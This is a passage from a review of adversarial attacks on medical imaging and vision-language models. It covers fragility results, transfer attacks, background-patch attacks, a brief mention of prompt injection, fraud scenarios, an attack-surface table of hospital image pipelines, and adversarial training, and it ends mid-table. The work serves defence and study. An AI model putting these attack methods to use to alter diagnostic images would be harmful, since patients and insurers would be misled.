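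Their chest X-ray model is also weak evidence about medical models that work well. It classified 94% of unaltered images correctly, but its AUROC was only 0.61, compared with 0.94 for the model that Finlayson and colleagues trained on images from the same collection. It probably got many images right only because it would have called almost any X-ray "healthy". The retinal and skin models were better, with AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.79, but failed just as completely under attack.

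Bortsova and colleagues object to the claim on different grounds. They consider black-box attacks more realistic, and in their experiments the perturbations became visible before the attacks reached full strength. They also point out that a perturbation of 0.02 on their scale was already faintly visible on chest X-rays but almost invisible on retinal photographs and pathology slides. If a smaller change is enough to attack a medical image but is also easier to see there, it isn't clear that the attacker has gained anything.

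A fair test would apply the same untargeted attack to medical and everyday image models of similar design and accuracy, with equally visible perturbations. Until someone does that, we can reasonably say that undefended medical models are extremely fragile, but not that they are more fragile than other undefended models.

### Texture, network size and sharp loss surfaces

Ma and colleagues offer two explanations for the fragility they measured, one of which concerns the images. They made saliency maps, which show where changing the pixels most affects the network's loss. In some medical images, the sensitive areas covered much more of the picture than in everyday photographs. The researchers suggest that rich biological texture makes the network respond to regions unrelated to the diagnosis.

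This is consistent with many small effects adding up, because a larger sensitive area gives the attacker more of the image to exploit. But the maps cover only a few images, and the researchers call the explanation partial because many everyday photographs also have complex textures.

They consider the size of the networks a more important cause. Designers built ResNet-50 to tell a thousand kinds of object apart, and deciding from a retinal image whether a patient needs a referral may be a much simpler task. The middle layers of the medical networks did seem to have learned simple patterns. According to this argument, a network too complex for its task develops a sharp loss surface, where a tiny change to the original image causes a steep rise in the loss.

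To look for sharp loss surfaces, the researchers shifted images by up to 8/255 in two directions, one taken from the network's own gradient and one from the gradients of separately trained networks. The loss rose steeply around the medical images and stayed fairly flat around the everyday photographs. This is better evidence that medical and everyday models differ than the comparison of budgets, because the researchers applied the same procedure to both. Still, a sharp loss surface is close to a description of vulnerability, so finding one does not show that the network's size caused it.

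The obvious test is to vary the size. *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness* compares ResNets with 8, 20, 32 and 50 layers and concludes that smaller networks are more robust. One of its tables gives these accuracies before and after a PGD attack:

| Images | 8 layers | 20 layers | 32 layers | 50 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 94.0% → 82.1% | 88.3% → 74.1% | 84.9% → 73.0% | 89.9% → 61.1% |
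| Skin | 88.1% → 82.4% | 89.6% → 74.5% | 88.0% → 80.0% | 89.6% → 74.9% |
| OCT (cross-sectional scans) | 78.1% → 47.3% | 71.0% → 62.6% | 62.8% → 57.1% | 88.7% → 68.0% |

The chest X-ray results support the conclusion, since the largest network lost 29 percentage points and the smallest only 12. The skin results support it weakly, because the 20-layer network lost as much as the 50-layer one. In the OCT results, the smallest network lost the most. The networks also differed in accuracy before the attack, especially on OCT scans, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of size.

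These accuracies are all far above the near-zero figures that Ma and colleagues reported, even though the budget for chest X-rays was nominally ten times larger. The networks or the attacks must have differed in some important way, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. Network size probably contributes to vulnerability in some cases, but it does not seem to be the main cause. The paper's advice to choose the simplest of several models with similar clean accuracy is still sensible.

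### Shared pretraining and transfer

Many medical networks start from ImageNet training (pretraining). Bortsova and colleagues tested whether this common starting point helps an attacker who has no access to the model being attacked, even to send it test images. They trained Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 networks on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and small sections of lymph node pathology slides, starting some networks from ImageNet pretraining and the others from random parameters. They then made adversarial examples for one network, the surrogate, and tried them on another, the target.

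To choose the budget, they tried six values between 0.01 and 0.06, compared samples of the altered images with the originals, and calculated a standard measure of visual similarity. They settled on 0.02, the highest value at which the changes were still subtle in all three kinds of image. As a control, they shuffled the positions of the altered pixels, which kept the amount of change the same but destroyed the pattern. At this budget, the shuffled version lowered the AUROC by no more than 0.01.

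The table gives the target model's AUROC, averaged over the FGSM and PGD attacks and the two designs. The surrogate and target models were trained on the same images.

| Target and surrogate | Retina | Chest X-ray | Pathology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained target, no attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Both pretrained, same design | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Both pretrained, different designs | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
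| Target without pretraining, no attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Neither pretrained, same design | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Neither pretrained, different designs | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

On retinal photographs, pretraining made an already damaging attack completely successful. It also helped the attacker on chest X-rays, but less. Pretraining had the opposite effect on pathology slides, where attacks transferred better between networks without it.

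Pretraining helped attacks transfer between networks more where it also improved ordinary accuracy more. It raised the clean AUROC by 0.08 on retinal photographs, by 0.03 on chest X-rays and not at all on pathology slides, though a pattern across only three kinds of image is suggestive at best. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that networks keep more of what they learned from ImageNet when it is useful, and that this shared knowledge makes them fail in similar ways. Two pretrained networks of the same design also start with identical parameters, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because pretraining also helped attacks transfer between different designs.

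The attack also weakened when the surrogate was trained on different patients from the target. In an experiment without pretraining, this change raised the target's AUROC under attack from 0.44 to 0.56 for retinal networks of the same design. When the researchers also halved the number of images available to the surrogate, the AUROC rose to 0.75, not far below the target's 0.86 without an attack.

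Finlayson and colleagues' black-box test gave the attacker all three advantages: the same design, the same training images and the same pretraining. The 0.01% accuracy on retinal photographs is therefore close to the worst case for a transferred attack. A manufacturer's model with private training images and an unusual design would probably fare better, but private images alone may not protect it. Bortsova and colleagues also fine-tuned pretrained networks on a small set of retinal images and attacked them using surrogates trained on images from different patients. The AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.13 when the designs matched, and to 0.45 when they differed.

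They recommend that developers of security-critical systems avoid standard components when doing so doesn't significantly reduce performance, and disclose less about how they built the system. That condition would be hard to meet for retinal photographs, because networks without pretraining were noticeably worse at finding disease in ordinary images. A clinic using such a network would accept more errors every day to make a rare attack harder.

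Pretraining helps explain how attacks transfer between models. It is a poor explanation of why a model fails when the attacker knows its parameters, because networks without pretraining can fail just as completely.

### Nonrobust features

Ilyas and colleagues (2019) proposed a more general explanation in *Adversarial examples are not bugs, they are features*. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not a person could recognise it. Some of these patterns are faint and easy to reverse. Relying on them makes a network accurate on ordinary images but also makes it fail under attack.

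Formally, a feature is any number a network computes from an image. It is useful if it correlates with the correct label. A useful feature is robust if that correlation survives the worst perturbation within the budget, and nonrobust if that perturbation makes it point to a different label. The outline of a kidney on a CT scan would be robust, because changing each pixel by a few grey levels leaves the outline in place. A nonrobust feature usually looks like noise to a person.

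*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* tested this idea on five public collections: pathology slides, chest X-rays for pneumonia, OCT scans, CT slices of organs and breast ultrasound images. The researchers shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels and used no pretraining. One experiment tested whether nonrobust features are useful on their own, and the other tested what happens when a network has to do without them.

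**Learning from nonrobust features alone.** The researchers first trained an ordinary network on each collection. For each training image that the network classified correctly, they picked a random class and used PGD, with 100 steps and a budget of 4/255, to alter the image so that the network predicted that class. They then replaced the image's correct label with the random one. An X-ray of healthy lungs, for instance, might now be labeled "pneumonia", though a radiologist would still see healthy lungs.

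Next, they trained a new network from scratch on these altered images and their wrong labels. The labels were now unrelated to the visible anatomy, so the only consistent link between image and label was the faint pattern that PGD had added. Finally, they tested the new network on unaltered images with their correct labels.

The new network did better than guessing on all five collections, which it should not have done if the added patterns were meaningless quirks of the first network. On pathology slides its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) was 59%, compared with 11% for guessing. On chest X-rays it was 82%, compared with 50%. A network can therefore learn to recognise real pneumonia fairly well from images whose labels contradict everything a radiologist would look at.

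For the second experiment, the researchers used a form of adversarial training that penalises the network both for wrong answers and for changing its answer when PGD alters the image by up to 4/255. This discourages the network from relying on nonrobust features, which PGD can reverse, although it may not remove them entirely.

The researchers tested each kind of network on ordinary images, images attacked with AutoAttack (a standard combination of strong attacks), and images with everyday faults such as blur, noise, JPEG compression and altered contrast.

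| Balanced accuracy | Pathology slides | OCT scans |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, ordinary images | 88.6% | 82.9% |
| Adversarially trained network, ordinary images | 76.1% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary network, images with everyday faults | 24.9% | 27.7% |
| Adversarially trained network, images with everyday faults | 45.8% | 60.9% |
| Adversarially trained network, under AutoAttack | 57.5% | 59.0% |

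Under AutoAttack, the ordinary networks scored almost zero on all five collections, while the adversarially trained ones scored between 57% and 74%. On unaltered images, networks that gave up nonrobust features scored 2 to 12 percentage points lower. On images with everyday faults, the adversarially trained networks did better on every collection except the pneumonia X-rays. Doubling the perturbation budget to 8/255 did not change the overall pattern.

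On four of these five collections, then, the networks that were weaker under attack were also weaker under everyday faults. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence has limits. The images were tiny, the faults were artificial, and the ordinary networks had no training on faulty images, though such training might have narrowed the gap. The study also didn't include images from a different hospital or scanner.

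Nonrobust features account for more than the other explanations considered here. They explain why a model can score high on a test and still fail completely under attack, and why networks trained separately on the same disease can share a weakness. They are also compatible with the arithmetic of small effects, which describes how a faint pattern can change a network's output but not why the network responds to that pattern. Texture, network size and pretraining could plausibly affect how strongly a particular model relies on such patterns, but none of these studies tested this.

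### Vision-language models

More recent attacks target vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and reply in text. Studies of these attacks tested general-purpose or research models, not authorised diagnostic devices, so the results do not measure the safety of the software described so far.

In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) attacked six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two specialised for medicine. They used 1,000 images, among them X-rays, CT and MRI scans, mammograms and skin photographs. They built the black-box attack using four public image-recognition models as surrogates.

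A program first outlines the part of the image that matters for the diagnosis, which the attack leaves unchanged. The attack then selects ten square areas of background and adjusts their pixels over 300 steps, so that the surrogates respond to them as they would to a picture associated with a chosen wrong diagnosis. Another term in the loss shifts the model's attention from the diseased area towards the altered background. In one example, a model that had reported a possible brain tumour described the altered scan as normal.

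The budget was 16/255, or 16 grey levels, far larger than in the attacks on classifiers. A language model judged how far each reply had moved towards a wrong but plausible diagnosis, on a scale from 0 to 1. The open general-purpose models scored 0.79 and 0.75, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored just under 0.5. With a budget of 4/255, one open model's score dropped from 0.74 to 0.43. These scores depend on the judge and are not rates of misdiagnosis. The GPT-5 results need particular caution because the best rival attack has a combined score of 0.225 in the text, while several rivals have 0.25 or more in a table.

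How well such attacks transfer in general is also uncertain. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, studied vision-language models on non-medical images and found that existing attacks often transferred poorly. Different models relied on different parts of the same picture, and changes to the background had little effect on the target. The background result seems to conflict with an attack that alters only the background. The attention term may explain part of the difference, since the score Ghosh and colleagues reported for Gemini fell from 0.46 to 0.27 without it.

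Misleading text can also cause errors. *Aloe-Vision* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2's performance on medical questions dropped significantly under adversarial conditions, especially when the attack used captions. Models that the researchers trained to resist misleading cues were more robust, including in medical specialties that the training did not cover. A perturbation budget cannot describe this kind of failure, because the attacker may not need to change any pixels.

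## Do such failures occur outside the laboratory?

There appears to be no confirmed case of an adversarial attack on a diagnostic device in clinical use. The risk of such an attack depends on who would gain from a wrong diagnosis and what they could access. Accidental failures are better documented, although most of the detailed evidence about them also comes from tests. Their likelihood depends on how often a device is used on poor images or unusual patients.

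### Who would gain from a wrong diagnosis?

Finlayson and colleagues describe hypothetical scenarios based on existing incentives, mainly financial ones. They cite an estimate that medical fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011, and note that some US doctors already choose whichever billing codes pay the most. They expect insurers to start requiring software to confirm certain diagnoses before paying, so anyone who could control the software's output would also control the payment.

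One possible attack is insurance fraud by a dermatologist. US dermatologists usually earn a fee for each procedure, and one in Florida received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. To prevent such fraud, an insurer might run every skin image through a classifier to confirm that surgery is necessary. A dishonest dermatologist could then add adversarial noise to images of harmless moles so that the classifier approves surgery. If they did this only in borderline cases, a human auditor would struggle to catch them, because specialists often disagree about such cases.

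A company testing a cancer drug could also have a financial motive to alter scans. Researchers often judge whether a treatment is working by the size of tumours on CT scans. If regulators required software to do the measuring, the company could alter the scans to get a favourable result, and could even publish them without much fear of discovery. One study put the median revenue from a cancer drug at up to $1.67 billion four years after approval.

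Insurers could cheat too. Suppose a government rule required them to cover eye surgery whenever software confirmed diabetic retinopathy. An insurer could add noise to mildly positive photographs and pay for fewer operations, and some patients would go without treatment.

In all these scenarios, the attacker handles the images as part of their normal work, so they don't have to break into anything. But the scenarios also assume that software makes the final decision on a payment or an approval. An attacker gains much less from fooling the software if a clinician still makes that decision.

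### Where could someone alter an image?

A medical image usually passes through several computers before a model analyses it. The scanner saves it in DICOM, the standard format for medical images, and sends it to the hospital's picture archiving and communication system (PACS). Other software may then copy it to the diagnostic model, which may run on a server outside the hospital.

| Stage | Access the attacker needs | What they could do |
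|---|---|---|
| Camera or scanner | Physical access to the equipment | Put an adversarial patch in front of the lens |
| Computer attached to the camera | A login, or a security flaw in the operating system | Alter each image before it leaves the clinic |
| Transfer across the network | A position on the network, and images sent without encryption | Intercept an image and pass on an altered one |
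| Image archive | A staff account, or a flaw in the server | Alter stored images |
| Software that feeds the model | Permission to change files waiting for analysis | Alter the model's copy and leave the clinician's untouched |

At every stage the attacker also needs the model's parameters, a similar model or the chance to send the model many test images.

Some of these openings exist in authorised products. Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025), in *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, looked for possible ways into 15 devices and judged 11 susceptible to an attacker who feeds altered data to the model. The possible way into MammoScreen, which is used to detect breast cancer, was the archive server. The possible way into IDx-DR was the Windows 7 computer supplied with the retinal camera, because that operating system has known flaws that an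 attacker could exploit remotely.

The researchers reached these judgements by matching product descriptions with published lists of flaws, not by attacking the devices. Where a manufacturer had not disclosed its algorithm, they guessed. The same group acknowledges in an earlier paper, Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues' *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (2024), that a known attack on a type of algorithm does not prove that a particular device is vulnerable to it.

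That earlier paper demonstrates an attack, though not on an imaging device. Elnawawy and colleagues used a known flaw in the Bluetooth link between a glucose meter and a diabetes app to send false readings to a model that predicts blood glucose. They used a published model because the maker of the commercial app they were imitating does not disclose its own. An attacker can therefore reach a medical model through an insecure accessory, even if the model itself is secure. An attack on images would work similarly but would need more data and a different entry point.

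Manufacturers have published little about how they assess these risks. Mitra and colleagues found that the public summaries for more than 65% of AI-enabled devices either did not explain how the manufacturer had assessed security or described a method they considered inadequate. A short summary may omit work that the manufacturer did, so the proportion of devices with inadequate assessments could be lower.

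### Has anyone carried out such an attack?

The closest thing to a documented case is AI Security Wire's *Incident Report* (2026), which describes an attack on a chest X-ray screening system at an NHS trust in the east of England. According to the report, the attacker used a service account to reach the software that passed images from the archive to the model. Over about six weeks, they tried to make the model miss disease by adding the same faint pattern to between 340 and 400 images, changing no pixel by more than 4/255. Radiologists also read every image, which limited the harm.

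The story is technically plausible, but the article is unsigned, names neither the trust nor the manufacturer, and appears to have no independent confirmation. The attack also supposedly produced confident negative results, which fits poorly with the claim that the manufacturer noticed it because unusually many scores fell in the middle of the range. Until the trust or a regulator confirms the incident, the story is best treated as an illustration of how an attack might work.

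The lack of confirmed cases offers some comfort, but not much. An adversarial example is designed to look normal, and a cancer missed because of one would look like any other missed cancer. Unless the hospital had kept a digital signature or an untouched copy of the original, an investigator would have little to check the image against. Record-keeping is also poor for cyberattacks in general. Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) reports that Po-Hao Chen, who chairs the security committee of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM), said nobody has published data on successful attacks against hospital radiology departments specifically.

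Plenty of evidence shows that criminals get into hospital networks. *Healthcare in Europe* cites at least 289 cybersecurity incidents at EU healthcare providers in 2024. Ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays, accounted for an estimated 71% of the incidents that disrupted patient care. In the US, the FBI counted 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches at healthcare organisations in 2025, more than in any other critical sector.

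RunSafe Security surveyed 551 healthcare professionals in the US, UK and Germany. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of Healthcare Organizations Report Medical Device Cyber-Attacks*, 24% of organisations had experienced attacks affecting medical devices in the past year, and 44% were using devices with known, unfixed flaws. RunSafe sells security products, so it has an interest in alarming figures.

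*Medico-legal considerations in post-mortem imaging data* lists unencrypted DICOM transfers, outdated operating systems and poor control over who can log in among radiology's weaknesses. *Clinical AI in Radiology* notes that attackers have already exploited flaws in image archives. *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk* (Yesil, November 2026) reported the recall of a widely used imaging system because of a security flaw.

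The American College of Radiology and SIIM endorsed new security guidance in 2025, and four of its authors presented it at SIIM's 2026 meeting. They see risks at nearly every transfer of data, from the order for a scan to the final report. Diagnostic software adds more transfers. AuntMinnie's *White paper endorsed by ACR, SIIM stresses cybersecurity* quotes a passage from the guidance saying that computer systems, including AI, "can boost efficiency but also create weak points". Radiology Business' *5 takeaways from new ACR, Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine cybersecurity* reports that most successful attacks exploit human behaviour, which is why the guidance emphasises staff training.

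### Aren't there easier ways to do harm?

A sceptic could still doubt that anyone would bother with adversarial examples. Someone who can alter an image can also delete it, replace it with another patient's or change the written report. An attacker with access to the archive can lock it and demand a ransom, which requires no knowledge of neural networks. Adding or removing a visible lesion would be a better way to fool both the clinician and the software, because adversarial noise leaves the image looking the same.

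Vision-language models may be even easier to attack. An attacker can hide instructions in text that the model will read, a technique called prompt injection. In AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note*, a speaker named Akinci D'Antonoli says anyone with an internet connection and some curiosity can now attempt this.

Finlayson and colleagues answer one of the sceptic's objections, that a fraudster would simply swap the images. Retinal photographs, X-rays and skin images are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so an insurer's software could compare each new image with the patient's earlier ones, or check whether a doctor had submitted the same patient's image under several names. These checks might catch a swapped image but would miss an adversarial example, because it is still a picture of the right patient.

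This is a good reply where the attacker has to deceive someone who will check the images later, as in insurance fraud or a drug trial. But it assumes that insurers run such checks, and without them swapping remains easier. The sceptic is probably right about sabotage and extortion, where the attacker may not care about being discovered.

Adversarial examples are therefore most useful to someone who wants repeated false results over a long period and needs every image to pass inspection. This threat is narrower than one might infer from the laboratory results, but it could grow if insurers and regulators give software more authority. Hospitals would also be slow to respond, so a vulnerable model installed today could still be running when attacking it becomes worthwhile. Finlayson and colleagues point out that in 2013 most US hospitals still used diagnostic codes published in 1978, although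 their replacement had come out in 1990.

### Poor images and probabilistic robustness

Devices can receive bad data without an attacker. Mitra and colleagues cite a study of adverse event reports to the FDA about AI-enabled devices. In over 80% of the events, problems with acquiring data meant that the device received wrong data or none. The study covers all kinds of medical device, not just imaging. It also includes only problems that somebody noticed and reported, which is easier when a device produces no result than when it produces a wrong one.

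Robust accuracy, the usual measure in attack studies, is a poor guide to this kind of failure, because a single harmful change counts against the model however unlikely it is to occur by chance. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* uses a different measure, the probability that the model is right after a random change:

*R*(*x*) = Pr[*f*(*x* + *δ*) = *y*]

The symbols mean the same as in the definition of robust accuracy, except that the change *δ* is now random. The researchers choose what kinds of change can occur, how likely each one is and how large it can be.

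Suppose someone makes 10,000 slightly blurred versions of one image and the model classifies 9,990 of them correctly. Its probabilistic robustness for that image is about 99.9%, but its worst-case robustness is zero because at least one version fails. A clinic worried about blur from shaky hands would want the first figure, while an insurer worried about fraud would want the second.

The researchers tested two common networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, on PathMNIST, a public collection of 107,180 images of bowel tissue in nine classes. PathMNIST is part of MedMNIST v2, a larger set of medical image collections, and 7,180 of its images are for testing. The researchers applied six types of corruption: two kinds of blur and changes in brightness, colour saturation, tissue stain and pixelation. The table gives the probability of a correct answer for four of them.

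| Corruption | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Colour saturation | 77.0% | 76.9% |
| Reduced brightness | 76.8% | 77.0% |
| Increased brightness | 62.8% | 67.9% |
| Defocus blur | 66.0% | 72.3% |
| Motion blur | 40.2% | 40.7% |

ResNet-18's accuracy was 90.7% on unaltered images. Even a change in colour saturation lowered it by about 14 percentage points, and motion blur lowered it by about 50. Both networks were relatively robust to changes in stain and pixelation.

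The researchers conclude that a network with better clean accuracy is not necessarily more robust, because ResNet-50 was the more accurate of the two but not always the more robust. The table gives this conclusion little support, since ResNet-50 did better in four of the five rows and was only 0.1 points behind in the other.

A bigger problem is that the results depend on which corruptions the researchers choose and how severe they are. The paper does not state how strong the blur or brightness changes were, so it's hard to know whether a laboratory would ever produce such images. The ordinary network in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* scored only 24.9% on MedMNIST pathology slides with a different mix of corruptions. The networks and measures differed too, but such a large gap suggests that neither figure is a good predictor of performance in a real clinic.

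Averages can also hide a local problem. If a clinic's camera overexposes its images, it will do so for every patient, so the system's performance there would be closer to its result for increased brightness than to its average across all conditions. Probabilistic robustness is the more useful measure for accidental failure, but only if the random changes resemble the faults a particular clinic is likely to have.

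### Errors in making the picture

In the examples so far, the picture was accurate until something altered it. With MRI and CT, software can introduce an error earlier, when it calculates the picture from the scanner's measurements, a step called reconstruction. Deep learning can produce a clear picture from fewer measurements, which makes an MRI scan quicker, but the network has to fill in what the scanner did not measure.

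Antun, Renna and colleagues (2020) reported in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction and the potential costs of AI* that tiny, almost invisible changes to the measurements or the image could severely distort the reconstructed picture. They also found that a small detail such as a tumour could fail to appear, and that some networks produced worse pictures when given more measurements.

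An error in image reconstruction is harder to catch than a wrong classification. A radiologist can look at an accurate scan and disagree with the classifier's label. But if the reconstruction has removed a tumour, the radiologist and any diagnostic software get an image without it, and only the raw measurements would show that it was missing.

Later researchers questioned whether deep learning is unusually unstable. Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, compared standard networks with an established mathematical method known to be stable, and found that the networks withstood both random noise and adversarial changes. Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, found that adversarial changes could damage images from both traditional methods and neural networks. Instability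 therefore seems to depend on the network and how it was trained, and traditional reconstruction is not a perfectly safe alternative.

Reza Forghani, who co-wrote the radiology security guidance, warned in 2026 that AI systems can affect reconstruction and add or remove artefacts, Healthcare in Europe reported. He gave no figures for how often this happens. The experiments above don't show this either, because the changes that proved most damaging were ones the researchers had searched for.

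### Unusual anatomy

A model can also fail on a clear, unaltered image because the patient's body is unusual. Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025), in *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, tested this with 100 images of rare anatomy and 100 of typical anatomy. The rare cases included extra fingers, a heart on the right side of the body and a horseshoe kidney, in which the two kidneys are joined. A busy hospital will still see some of these cases. About one person in 500, for example, has a horseshoe kidney.

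The researchers asked 25 vision-language models simple questions about the images, such as how many fingers a hand had or which side the heart was on. These questions need little medical knowledge, so a wrong answer suggests that the model misread the image. Three medical students answered the same questions.

| | Typical anatomy | Rare anatomy |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 25 models | 71% | 28% |
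| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 40.0% |
| MedGemma 4B (a medical model) | 69.9% | 33.0% |
| Medical students | 91.2% | 83.0% |

In their wrong answers, the models seem to have relied little on the image and given the answer that is right for most people. When the patient had a single fused kidney, they answered "two" 96% of the time. When a hand had more than five fingers, they answered "five" 74% of the time.

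Simple remedies did not close the gap. The largest model in one family had more than 100 times as many parameters as the smallest, but scored 25.9% on rare anatomy, while the smallest scored 25.0%. Warning the models that the image might show something rare raised accuracy by 4 to 14 percentage points for most of those tested and lowered it for one. When the researchers let leading models answer "unsure", the models did so for only 2.5% of the rare cases, so a clinic could not have relied on them to flag their mistakes.

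Mayer and colleagues also asked a small set of questions about what a doctor should do next, and three models did better on rare anatomy than on typical anatomy. They did so because they tended to choose the more cautious option, not because they had recognised the rare anatomy. The cautious option happened to be correct for the rare cases and wrong for the typical ones, so a test made up only of rare cases would have made these models look safe.

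This evidence is limited. The models were general-purpose or research systems, most of them from 2025, and newer ones may do better. None was an authorised diagnostic device, and a network trained for one task, such as grading retinopathy, might fail on different patients or for different reasons. The researchers also acknowledge that miscounting kidneys is not direct evidence that a model would harm a patient. But the test used genuine images that medical students could usually read correctly, and it did not depend on a hypothetical attacker or an artificial fault.

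## How does adversarial training work, and what does it gain in diagnostic models?

Adversarial training makes a network harder to fool by altering images to mislead it throughout training and teaching it the correct diagnosis for each one. Dong and colleagues describe it as the defence that has received the most attention. The protection lies in the network's parameters, so the finished model needs no extra software and runs as fast as an ordinary one. The method targets small, deliberately chosen perturbations, so it would not teach a model to recognise a horseshoe kidney, in which the two kidneys are fused. Changing an image of two ordinary kidneys by a few grey levels doesn't produce an image of a fused one.

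### The min-max objective

Ordinary training searches for the parameters that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues replaced each image's loss with the highest loss that an attacker could cause by altering it:

min over *θ* of E[ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

The expression is easiest to read from the inside out. *L* is the loss of a network with parameters *θ* on image *x* with the change *δ* added, when the correct diagnosis is *y*. *S* is the set of permitted changes, usually all those within the perturbation budget. The "max" represents the attacker's search for the permitted change that raises the loss the most. E averages this maximum loss over images and their correct labels. The "min" represents the developer's search for the parameters that make this average as low as possible.

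Suppose a network gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 90% for an original image but only 10% for the worst altered version. The usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so it is about 0.1 for the original and 2.3 for the altered version. Adversarial training adjusts the network to reduce the loss on the altered version, whereas ordinary training uses only the loss on the original, which is already low.

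If the inner maximum were close to zero for every possible image, no permitted change could fool the network. But nobody can check every change, so developers use PGD to find a very damaging one and treat it as the worst.

The worst perturbation changes whenever the parameters do, so it isn't obvious that training on these examples reduces the maximum loss. Mądry and colleagues justify this training with Danskin's theorem, from optimisation. It implies that once you have found the worst perturbation, adjusting the parameters to reduce the loss there also reduces the maximum. The theorem assumes a smooth function and an exact maximum, but a typical network isn't smooth and PGD only approximates the maximum. In their experiments, the loss on adversarial examples still fell consistently during training.

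### Why this changes what a network learns

The imaginary linear model from earlier shows what adversarial training rewards. Suppose that 1,000 of its 150,528 inputs cover a haemorrhage and differ by 0.3 between diseased and healthy images. The other 149,528 inputs differ by only 0.002, or half a grey level. Every weight has a size of 0.01 and the sign that helps separate diseased from healthy images.

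| | 1,000 inputs over the haemorrhage | 149,528 faint inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Gap they create between diseased and healthy scores | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Furthest that a one-level attack can move the score through them | 0.04 | 5.9 |

On unaltered images, the faint inputs and the haemorrhage are equally useful, so ordinary training doesn't favour either. But an attack can use the faint inputs to shift the model's score almost twice as far as they separate the classes. Adversarial training would therefore shrink their weights and make the model rely on the haemorrhage. The faint inputs are nonrobust features, and a network that stops using them often loses some accuracy on unaltered images.

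### One training step

1. The software takes a batch of training images, say 32 chest X-rays, with their correct labels.
2. It holds the parameters fixed and runs PGD on each image, looking for a change within the budget that raises the loss as far as possible. On small colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of two grey levels each and a budget of eight levels.
3. It keeps the original labels. If the network now calls an X-ray of pneumonia healthy, the label is still "pneumonia".
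4. It calculates the loss on the altered images and adjusts the parameters to reduce it, exactly as in ordinary training. Then it moves on to the next batch.

Giving an altered image its original label is justified only if the changes allowed are small. If they are large enough to hide a faint lesion, some labels could become wrong, and the network would train on mislabeled images.

Many developers also include unaltered images, but networks often use batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network according to their average and spread in the current batch. Altered images can have different averages, so mixing them with unaltered ones distorts the scale for both. *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* reports that chest X-ray models did best with separate normalisation for altered and unaltered images.

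### Why the examples must be fresh

An adversarial example exploits the gradients of one network at one point in its training. After further training, the network may handle that example correctly but still fail on a slightly different version of the same image. A fixed set of altered images therefore goes out of date, and the network can learn just the patterns specific to that set.

In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) tried the approach that takes less computation. They generated a set of adversarial examples in advance, retrained their network on them, and then repeated the process with new examples generated for the retrained network. This did not make the network more robust. Its robustness improved only when they generated the examples during training.

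The attack used in training must also be strong enough. Mądry and colleagues found that, when large perturbations were allowed, networks trained on FGSM examples overfitted to the narrow range of perturbations FGSM produces and had no robustness against PGD. PGD helps prevent this overfitting because it starts from a random point, so the same X-ray receives a different perturbation each time it comes up in training.

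Generating new adversarial examples for each batch makes training take much more computation. An ordinary training step runs the network forwards once to calculate the loss and backwards once to calculate the gradient. Each PGD step adds another run in each direction, so training with seven PGD steps takes eight pairs of runs per batch instead of one.

The extra time in practice depends on the task. Dong and colleagues timed one pass through the training images on a single graphics processor:

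| Task | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying retinal photographs | 16.2 s | 53.5 s |
| Classifying skin images | 17.3 s | 65.1 s |
| Outlining skin lesions | 13.8 s | 148.5 s |
| Outlining lungs on X-rays | 14.4 s | 155.0 s |

Adversarial training took three to four times as long as ordinary training for classification, and about 11 times as long for outlining. Elsewhere, the same survey gives a general figure of up to dozens of times, which is higher than its own measurements. The extra time is all in training, so clinics don't wait longer for results.

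### TRADES

Standard adversarial training uses a single loss, so a developer who wants a different balance between ordinary images and attacked ones can adjust it only indirectly. TRADES, which *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) introduced, separates the two goals. It divides a network's errors under attack into natural errors, which the network makes on unaltered images, and boundary errors, in which it is right about the original but a permitted change carries the image across the boundary between diagnoses. The loss has a term for each. In the notation of *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), the loss for one image is:

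*L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) + *β* · KL(*p*(*x*adv) ‖ *p*(*x*))

The left-hand term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. In the other term, *p*(*x*) is the list of probabilities the network gives for the original image, and *p*(*x*adv) is the list for the altered version. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how much the two lists differ and is zero if they are identical. PGD searches for the altered version that makes this difference as large as possible.

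The weight *β* sets the price of changing an answer. Suppose that a patient has the disease and that two networks give it these probabilities:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of disease, original image | 90% | 75% |
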